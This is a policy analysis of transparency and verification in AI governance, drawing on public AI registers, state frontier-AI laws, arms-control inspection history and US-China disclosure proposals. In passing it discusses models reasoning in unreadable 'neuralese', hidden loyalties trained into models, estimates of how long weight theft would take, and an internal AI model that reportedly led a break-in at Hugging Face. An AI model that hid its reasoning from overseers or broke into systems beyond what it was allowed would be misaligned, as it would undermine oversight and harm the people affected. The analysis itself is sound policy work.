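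Systems listed as "for employees" can still cause harm. The Canada Border Services Agency uses one of them, Fuzzy Search, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry lists what the tool does, but Das and colleagues found that it contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether a match is a hint to an officer or triggers a compulsory search.

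The register has the same problem throughout. Its entries describe efficiency gains and technical features in some detail but rarely mention staff training, errors or when a person takes over. Many acknowledge uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others present difficult tasks, such as checking identity documents, as if the software did them reliably.

Canada has required impact assessments for automated decision systems since 2019, but few register entries show a completed one. Das and colleagues also cite a Western University tracker that lists published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The 4% figure is probably the most worrying number in the study, because register entries are short by design and departments are supposed to deal with the risks in the impact assessment.

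The register does not list Chinook by name, though it may include the tool under another name. Chinook is a prominent tool that helps process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and it has drawn public criticism for years. An applicant who has read about Chinook and searches for it will find nothing, which defeats much of the purpose of a public list.

Das and colleagues conclude that registers like this one risk becoming "a performative compliance exercise". That seems too harsh a verdict on the whole idea. They acknowledge that they studied descriptions and not the systems themselves, and they could criticise Fuzzy Search only because the border agency had listed it. In the EU, a tool that rates the risk of travellers would probably go into the closed section of the database, where researchers could not find it. Canada's register has little information about what matters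 most to people affected by a decision, but it gives them and their lawyers somewhere to start.

Britain asks for more detail per tool. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to explain what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use the result. The government made the records mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records by January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025).

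US federal agencies have had to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses, excluding defence and national-security systems, since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, examined 23 agencies in 2023 and found that 20 had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. The British and American counts date from the early years of each duty and may be out of date. They suggest that an order to disclose achieves little at first if nobody checks the results, and in the American case it took an outside auditor to find the errors.

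### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Developer to state | State to public | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use risk summaries every three months | Yearly aggregated report to the Legislature and governor from 2027, with no express duty to publish | Filings exempt from records law; lawful federal activity; conflicting federal contracts |
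| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries every three months; ownership details | List of registered developers; yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 | Filings exempt from records law; lawful federal activity; government developers; Empire AI; academic research |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries every three months; ownership details; redacted audit from 2028 | List of registered developers; yearly report to the legislature and governor by January 2029 | Filings and unredacted audits exempt from records law; lawful federal activity; government developers |
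| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for systemic-risk models | List of systemic-risk models; searchable database of high-risk systems | Military, defence and national security; closed entries for policing and migration; confidential business information |
| Canada's AI register | None | 409 systems from 42 organisations | Few impact assessments; little on human review |
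| UK transparency records | None | One record per tool | Some security-sensitive tools |
| US agency inventories | None | Yearly list of AI uses | Defence and national-security systems |

Developers report specific events under their own names within hours or days, while the three states pass on only anonymous totals, once a year and mainly to other officials. Most of what the public learns about frontier models under these laws therefore comes from the developers' own frameworks and transparency reports. Those documents are useful, but companies write them about themselves, and the states keep confidential the filings that would let outsiders check them.

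The table also shows a gap between the laws on frontier models and the registers of government AI. The laws require governments to disclose little about their own conduct, and the registers do not cover what regulators do with developers' information. As a result, neither reveals much about how a regulator handles a frontier model. If New York's office spent six months on one company's incident report and a day on another's, no duty in the table would reveal the difference.

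The exclusions are broadest for the most coercive uses of AI, such as war, intelligence, policing and border control. Security is a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, especially about operational details. But most exclusions apply to whole categories of activity, so they also cover facts that would be safe to release, such as how many systems a police force uses or whether anyone has assessed them.

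### The regulator in three congressional proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California, New York and Illinois could continue alongside federal regulation.

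The proposals would give the regulator different jobs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

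These differences affect what the regulator would need to disclose. Each approval under the MONITOR Act would be a decision with a date and an outcome, so the regulator could fairly easily publish it with reasons. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators who work inside a company every day would influence it through conversations and informal warnings, which leave a much poorer record. The regulator would therefore need stricter rules about keeping notes.

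None of these powers includes a duty to publish, so that duty has to come from other clauses or other laws. A regulator in the Commerce Department would be subject to FOIA by default, which would give the public more access to filings than it has under the three state laws. But Congress could exempt developers' submissions, as California, New York and Illinois each did, with a single sentence that would be easy to miss in a long bill about dangerous models.

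## Deciding how much to disclose and to whom

When lawmakers exempt developers' filings from FOIA, they choose who may read them. The same record of a training run could go to a rival state, a cleared auditor, a group of outside experts or the public, and each could use it differently.

### Four audiences

A rival state can use the record to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, and can retaliate if it isn't. It is also best placed to exploit anything else the record reveals, such as how quickly a country could switch its data centres to military work. An auditor with security clearance can read the most sensitive files and report only a conclusion, but audit teams are small, and outsiders have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

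Outside experts, including academics and employees of rival laboratories, may notice mistakes that auditors miss. Competitors have good reason to expose a laboratory's recklessness, though they may all play down a danger if the remedy is stricter rules for the whole industry. Whoever chooses the experts could also leave out those likely to criticize. Publishing the record avoids that problem and lets courts, journalists and voters use it too. But publication also gives the record to thieves and hostile states, and nobody can take it back.

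Recent laws and voluntary commitments favour disclosure to narrower audiences, but according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), private disclosure alone cannot build public trust. Making one kind of information public also does not guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have released model weights for anyone to download, but Stanford University (2025) describes all three as quite opaque about their practices.

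### The transparency-security trade-off

Access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a formal model of this transparency-security trade-off to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In the model, state A watches state B. In each period B can pay to develop a new weapon in secret, with some chance of success. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B admits inspectors. But the inspectors may learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough that B prefers to comply, but doesn't help A so much that A prefers to exploit what it has learned.

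To see how the requirements interact, suppose the two states are bargaining over something worth 100. A conflict would leave A with 55 and B with 40, and would destroy the remaining 5. A won't accept a deal worth less than 55, so B can get at most 45. A secret attempt to arm reduces B's value by 1 and has a 10% chance of success, which would raise B's value to 80. If the attempt fails and A detects it, the deal ends in conflict. Anything received next period is worth 90% of what it would be worth if received today.

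Without inspectors, A catches 30% of failed attempts. Complying is worth 40.5 to B today (90% of 45). Cheating is worth 41.4, after accounting for its cost, the small chance of getting 80, and the larger chance of getting either 40 or 45. B would therefore cheat, and because A knows this, they make no deal.

Limited inspections raise the detection rate to 70%, but what the inspectors learn shifts 1 unit of conflict value from B to A. Unrestricted inspections raise the detection rate to 95% and shift 10 units.

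| Inspections | Detection rate | A's value in a conflict | B's value from complying | B's best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 55 | 40.5 | 41.4, by cheating secretly | No deal |
| Limited | 70% | 56 | 39.6 | 39.0, by cheating secretly | Deal |
| Unrestricted | 95% | 65 | 31.5 | 38.6, by expelling the inspectors and arming | No deal |

Unrestricted inspections catch nearly everything, but they fail because A would need 65 to stay in the deal, which leaves too little for B. If even the limited inspections shifted 5 units, complying would be worth only 36 to B, and none of the three arrangements would work.

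Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. So distrust alone doesn't explain why arms control fails. In an extension where both states can arm and inspect, they find that a severe enough trade-off between transparency and security for either state prevents any deal. For symmetric transparency, this means two-way inspection has to be safe for the more secretive state as well as the more open one.

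The historical cases in the article fit the theory well. Iraq, for example, obstructed weapons inspectors partly because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. But nobody can measure the values in the equations for a real negotiation, so the model is more useful for explaining failures than for deciding how much access is safe.

In principle, an independent inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off. But both states would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep spies out, and Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq.

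### What a rival could learn from AI monitoring

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. Large AI clusters are fairly easy to find because they use so much power and so many chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this kind of overlap as a basic difficulty for arms control. A monitor who checks how a cluster has used its chips could also learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A rival could also store harmless-looking reports and analyse them again later with better AI.

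Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitor collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can be done against a hostile state. If it can't, a vicious circle is likely: states that fear spying restrict access, opponents of the agreement cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows.

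Information about a rival's progress can also change how a state behaves. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model in which revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether states discover that they are close or far apart. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut more corners on safety, even if neither has learned anything it could use to attack the other.

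### Four options for a US-China agreement

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has described in some detail what different levels of disclosure might involve. Its AI 2040 plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The main proposal, Plan A, is a US-China agreement that each side could verify without trusting the other. The group considered four options, and wanted any disclosure rules to keep model weights safe from state hackers and let consumers keep using frontier models.

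Under total research transparency, the group's favourite, the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation from every frontier project. Some data centres would only run approved models for customers. Others would do research and train new models, and these would keep three databases:

- An opaque database would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. Nobody could view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
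- An internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Only people within the security boundary could open it directly.
- A public database would record everything that entered or left the research data centre.

Anyone could request material from the internal database, and anything released would be added to the public one. People could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run their own experiments on models still in training. Outgoing data would share a connection capped at about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for bandwidth.

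The cap is mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights, but it is less strict than it looks, because a thief using the full speed allowed could copy out a hypothetical one-terabyte model in about 12 days. The thief would have to outbid everyone else for that whole time, and the public database would hold a copy of the traffic, so the protection depends partly on somebody noticing the theft.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their computers would be in a guarded site with US and Chinese auditors. The public would get reports that both governments had approved and perhaps redacted. Model weights would go to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers could come and go, so they could carry ideas out in their heads.

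Algorithmic security would stop that leak by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. So little information could leave that even the auditors' own governments would have to rely on the auditors' judgement. The fourth option, a halt, would ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Governments would declare their computing power and accept physical inspections, but there would be no new research to disclose.

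| Option | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Does it open governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, except for weights and some other data | About 67% | Yes for frontier research, including government projects |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; the public gets approved reports | About 47% | To the other state's auditors, but only slightly to the public |
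| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | About 14% | Barely, even to the other state |
| Halt | No large-scale research takes place | No estimate | To inspectors checking computing power |

The AI Futures Project calls the percentages very rough and says its members are not security experts. Total transparency leaks less than 100% of progress because some of it consists of things like very large datasets, which are harder to pass on than an idea. If the estimates are even roughly right, filtering is not worth doing, because it reduces leaks by less than a third and hides most of what the public would otherwise see. Much greater secrecy would require confining the researchers, and many would probably refuse.

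None of the options fully opens a government to its citizens. Even total transparency covers research data centres but not the meetings where officials decide what to ban. The public could see the technical evidence and judge whether a decision was reasonable, but might never learn the real reason for it.

### The case for publishing the research

The AI Futures Project accepts that publishing algorithms would help covert projects, but it worries more about poor regulation. If research stays secret, officials who want to know whether a training method is dangerous have to ask employees of the companies they regulate. Publishing the research would let academics, nonprofits and competitors check a company's argument that its system is safe. A company that planned to cheat would also struggle to predict which outside analysis might catch it.

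Publication could also reduce companies' incentive to take risks. Many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning because it may show signs of bad intentions. A company might still develop a model that reasons in a form people can't read, sometimes called neuralese, for fear that a rival will do it first. If competitors could see and copy the method immediately, the company would gain much less from it. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, since even a few weeks' lead can be valuable.

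The group's point about hidden loyalties applies to governments as well as companies. A government could secretly order a company to train political bias into its models. Under filtered transparency, one state's auditors might share the bias, and the other's might be too busy to notice. With public training records, outsiders could find the bias unless both governments colluded to hide the evidence.

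The group also warns that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private. It expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

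### Objections to total transparency

A technical objection is that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little. Defenders of Plan A reply that most algorithmic progress only helps with enormous computing power, and that the plan would also restrict work on new algorithms. They may be right, but governments would need to be fairly sure before they started, because they could not withdraw a published algorithm.

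*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique whose author likes the idea of public knowledge about AI training, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The critic argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of contest. One of the plan's authors replied that shared information would still be better than the present situation, and that the group would welcome a better procedure. That comparison is fair, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know how it might lose a dispute.

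The critique also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal. It puts Chinese models perhaps eight months behind American ones and notes that China leads in many other technologies. The reply was that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. This is true, but it suggests one side will usually be reluctant. Daley similarly argues that a leader has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to be lasting and decisive.

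The most serious objection to symmetric transparency concerns surveillance of the public. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that conversations with AI systems should stay private, but the plan would give government monitors physical access to the data centres where people use AI. According to the critique, the plan would cap AI use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, if there is a full guarantee that nobody stores the data, and at the equivalent of 100 billion if there is no such guarantee.

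The author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that Plan A would still work with far more private use. Raising the cap would help but would not make governments respect it. The United States and China would each have strong reasons to check the other's training runs, but little reason to protect the privacy of the other's citizens.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

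Outside reviewers currently get much less access than any of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The METR researcher who ran its Frontier Risk Report describes the process in the blog Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to decide in advance what argument it would make about the risk of losing control of AI, then write questions each obviously connected to that risk. When it asked whether their models reasoned in neuralese, all four participating companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said they did not. But METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

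The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many new considerations. In a separate exercise, one METR employee tested a company's systems from the inside for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going.

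This is one participant's account, and METR has an interest in getting more access. But the restrictions it describes are specific, and they show how a company can limit a review without refusing to cooperate. An auditor under the Illinois law will at least have a legal right of access, though only to check compliance with that law. Governments also disclosed nothing in return for the access that companies gave METR.

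The researcher would prefer total transparency but expects the world to settle for third-party auditing, and is most hopeful about assessors who work inside the companies. Assessors on site can investigate unexpected problems that they wouldn't have known to ask about in a questionnaire.

### Sharing internal models with rival laboratories

Under a more modest proposal, internal model transparency, laboratories would share their finished models instead of their research. Once a laboratory started using a new model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at competing laboratories.

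The main aim is to slow the race to automate AI research. A laboratory with the best coding model can use it to build better models of every kind, so its competitors feel they have to keep up. If they could all use that model, each would have less reason to rush to build its own. Laboratories guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff used Anthropic's coding tool in the period before GPT-5's release.

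Competitors could also test a model for dangers before the public encountered it. An internal research model led the July break-in at Hugging Face, and safety teams at other laboratories might have found the problem earlier with access to the model.

The rule would be easier to check than total transparency, because an inspector would only need to confirm that outsiders were getting the same model as the company's own staff. Even that could be difficult, since a company might offer outsiders a weakened version or charge so much that nobody used it. In the short term, sharing could also speed up AI progress by helping slower companies catch up. Every additional user might also misuse the model, which is a serious concern if its developer has judged it too dangerous to release.

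A rule requiring internal model transparency would make companies transparent to one another, but not to the public unless it also covered independent evaluators. It would not make governments transparent. The rule could include a government that ran its own frontier model, but that government would almost certainly claim a security exemption.

### A rule for choosing the audience

The options so far mostly set one level of openness for a whole project. Choosing an audience for each kind of information would be better, based on how much harm a leak would do and how much outside scrutiny would help. Scrutiny helps most when outsiders are likely to find errors that insiders would miss or hide, and when someone can still act on the findings.

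| | Outside scrutiny adds a lot | Outside scrutiny adds little |
|---|---|---|
| A leak would do little harm | Publish promptly: safety policies, most test results, regulators' criteria and decisions | Keep on file and release on request: routine administrative records |
| A leak would do serious harm | Show cleared auditors from several institutions and publish their conclusions: details of dangerous capabilities, regulators' secret tests | Restrict as tightly as possible: model weights, security keys |

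*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly argues that laboratories need not share everything about unreleased models, but should publish their policies for deciding when to build more powerful models and how to handle dangerous capabilities.

Algorithms are the hardest case, because a leak could do serious harm and outside scrutiny could add a lot. The AI Futures Project would publish them as part of an agreement that also limited what anyone could do with them. Without such an agreement, publication would help covert projects and foreign competitors, whose own work would stay secret. For now, it seems better to disclose algorithms to cleared auditors and a wider group of outside experts, provided the companies don't choose them.

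When it's unclear how widely to share information, it makes sense to start with the narrower audience, since a government or company can widen access later but can't undo a release. Both could easily use this approach as an excuse for permanent secrecy, so each restriction needs an expiry date, after which whoever holds the information must justify keeping it closed. The same rules should apply to the inspectors. The White House could then reserve its hacking benchmarks for cleared auditors, but would have to publish its review procedure.

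## Setting up mutual inspection between states

International inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites since the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile factories in 1988, and inspections of chemical plants followed in the 1990s. An AI agreement could borrow much of this practice, but it would face the same problems. The three arrangements that gave Washington and Moscow the most equal access to each other have all broken down.

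### Declarations, notifications, inspections and disputes

US-Russian arms control treaties have been verified in much the same way for decades. According to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), each side relies first on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. Data exchanges and on-site inspections cover what these miss, and a joint commission meets to discuss problems.

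New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, shows how the steps fit together. Each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. Each side then notified the other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Inspectors checked the declarations by choosing a missile at short notice and counting its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

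A few such visits can deter a lot of cheating. Suppose a state has 200 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on ten of them. If inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles in the first year, and about a 79% chance over three years. But this only works for declared missiles. Finding hidden ones depends mostly on satellites and spies.

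The procedure is weakest at resolving disputes, because a commission made up of the two parties can't overrule either one. In 2013, the United States began raising concerns about a Russian missile that it believed broke the INF Treaty. Russia denied the violation each time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission in October 2016, but nobody there had the power to decide who was right.

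### Three treaties with equal rights

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a very similar first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the treaty dealt with this by letting up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant for up to 13 years and watch its gates around the clock. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could weigh, measure and scan rail cars large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an opened missile canister.

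The United States had no factory that raised the same problem, but for reciprocity it opened a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, to the same number of Soviet inspectors. The first 24 Americans and 21 Soviets arrived at their posts on July 2, 1988. If the Soviet Union later stopped making the lookalike missile for a year, both sides would lose their right to watch the gates. The Soviet inspectors probably learned little at Magna that affected their country's security, but Moscow would have found it much harder to accept American residents at Votkinsk without inspectors of its own in Utah.

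All inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on June 1, 2001 (The Jerusalem Post, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), although the treaty's ban had no end date. When the later dispute over a Russian missile escalated in December 2018, Russia said it would not let US inspectors look at the missile (Reuters, 2018), and the United States had no treaty right to insist. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The old inspections might not have found the missile anyway, since they concerned declared sites, but an AI agreement should keep its inspections in force for at least as long as its limits.

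New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The department also reported that both sides used all 18 in the first year and had exchanged more than 2,200 notifications by the spring of 2012. The two sides also shared flight-test data equally, for up to five launches a year (NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* calls this "a parity basis").

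New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to whether the inspections worked. Without inspectors, the State Department could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

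The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's whole territory. Each state could fly only as many missions a year as it agreed to receive, up to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, and members could examine each aircraft and its sensors before certifying them to check that they met the limit. Officials from the observed state flew on board. Any member could buy a copy of the pictures, so small states without satellites could get the same evidence as large ones.

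The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. The rule that members share their pictures, one of the treaty's best features, became a weakness once a country could leave and still get the pictures from its allies. The treaty still applies among the remaining members, most of them European.

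| Agreement | Who inspects whom | Main inspection right | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | The US and Russia inspect each other | Up to 30 resident inspectors each at one plant | Inspections ended in 2001; US withdrew in 2019 |
| New START | The US and Russia inspect each other | 18 inspections each a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Open Skies | Members fly over one another | Flight quotas, up to 42 a year | In force without the US and Russia |
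| Non-Proliferation Treaty | An agency inspects non-nuclear states | Safeguards on all civilian nuclear material | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | An agency inspects all members | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request | In force |

The two treaties that still include the great powers both use a standing agency, and one of them is openly unequal. Both have well over a hundred members, so they can survive a quarrel between two members that would end a bilateral treaty. Their survival therefore doesn't show that unequal treaties last longer.

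There is little sign of a replacement for New START. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, to discuss nuclear risks but made no major breakthroughs, according to Associated Press' *China and Russia say they and U.S. agree on UN reforms* (2026) and Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Just before the meeting, Fox News asked Trump whether he would insist on inspections, and he gave no clear answer, according to Kommersant's *Trump Allows for Nuclear Inspections in Russia, China and the US* (2026).

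### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the voluntary offers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their civilian nuclear material.

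Under full safeguards, a state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors measure what is there, and the agency compares their results with the list to see whether any material is missing. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the system's strength to cross-checking. The agency compares states' declarations with inspectors' findings and with other information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

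Industrial states without nuclear weapons objected to this arrangement during the negotiations. West Germany and Japan, for example, feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the agency, except those directly significant to national security. Britain made a similar offer, and by 1989 each of the five nuclear states had concluded a "voluntary offer agreement".

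These agreements eased the complaint but did not remove the inequality. The nuclear state decides which facilities to offer and can take them off the list. The agency then chooses which of them to inspect, and it has chosen only a few. This is a sensible use of its budget, because a state that already has a legal weapons programme has little reason to divert material from a civilian reactor. But with so few inspections, the offers did little to equalise the commercial burden, which was their purpose.

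An AI agreement could easily repeat this problem. The United States and China might open some commercial data centres to inspectors, exempt military ones, and present the arrangement as equal treatment. Other states would be right to ask whether the inspections covered the systems that worried them.

### Managed access and the American refusal

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every member. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, which makes the convention a better precedent for AI than the missile treaties are.

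If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

The inspected state then has a right to managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. In return, if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying, because otherwise it could use managed access to avoid inspection.

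The 1998 law with which the US Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power would probably put the country in breach. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades, so nobody has tested the American refusal or managed access in a real confrontation. Members may have feared embarrassment if they found nothing, or a retaliatory request against themselves. AI negotiators should therefore be careful about citing this power, the convention's most intrusive, as proof that such inspections work.

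### How inspection in Iraq became intelligence gathering

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM had few resources of its own, so governments lent it staff, surveillance flights and technical equipment. Many of its experts therefore had employers at home who wanted to know what they saw.

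Iraq hid weapons documents and moved them ahead of inspections, and UNSCOM responded by intercepting Iraqi communications with help from several governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work for its own intelligence. In March the Washington Post reported that American spies had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. By then the inspectors had left, and the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, hitting targets that included the security organisations around Saddam Hussein.

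The two purposes were hard to separate even for an honest inspector, because the units that hid Iraq's weapons files also guarded its president. Anyone who learned how the concealment worked also learned something about how to find him. This is an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off, but data centres that mix civilian and intelligence work could easily produce similar cases.

UNSCOM's successor, set up in December 1999, hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted inspectors to accept intelligence from governments without giving them inspection findings in return. An AI inspectorate should adopt both rules.

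It should also let the inspected state examine every device that inspectors bring, as Open Skies members did with cameras, and keep a sealed copy of everything the inspectors record. These measures would make it much harder to repeat what the Post described, but an inspector could still tell an old colleague about a visit. Under a one-way rule, governments that get nothing back may also be less willing to share what they know.

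### When states share secrets with an international body

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines why a government that discovers cheating may want to expose it but hesitate to do so. Exposing the violation could reveal the satellite, informant or intercepted call behind the discovery. An international body that can keep secrets can avoid this problem by investigating the claim without publishing the source.

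Carnegie and Carson tested whether states share more intelligence with an international agency that can protect it. They studied the IAEA, which became better at receiving and protecting intelligence in the 1990s. Using data on disclosures to the agency and the known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that states then shared more intelligence and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment. The trade and investment cases are relevant to AI because the secrets often belong to companies.

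The increase in sharing is the more convincing result. The decline in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reforms, because the reforms came just after the Cold War ended and inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and both events could have changed how states behaved. Still, it is plausible that a government won't report a rival's secret training run to a body that leaks.

Carnegie and Carson also point out that this arrangement gives hidden influence to the states with the best intelligence. They can share tips about their enemies and withhold tips about their friends, and outsiders can't see which tips the agency received or ignored. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by publishing how many tips it received, how many it pursued and why it dropped the rest, without identifying the sources.

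### What carries over to AI

Declarations and notifications carry over well to AI hardware. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them much as they counted missiles. Krawec, who examined 24 of the IAEA's tools, suggests that data centre operators could file inventories of their chips, servers and networking equipment. She rates this as hard to do soon, because no international body has the authority to demand the inventories. An open database of public information about AI would be much easier, since researchers could build one without permission.

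Monitoring a site's exits works badly for software. American inspectors at Votkinsk could watch the gates for missiles because a missile stage is several metres long and has to leave by rail or road. A model's weights can be copied to a storage device or sent over a network while the original stays in place, so inspectors can't detect a transfer by counting what remains. They have to check what the chips are doing instead. The Federation of American Scientists proposes relying more on remote sensing for nuclear weapons now that on-site inspection looks politically implausible. For AI, remote sensing would help inspectors find large data centres but would reveal very little about what runs inside them.

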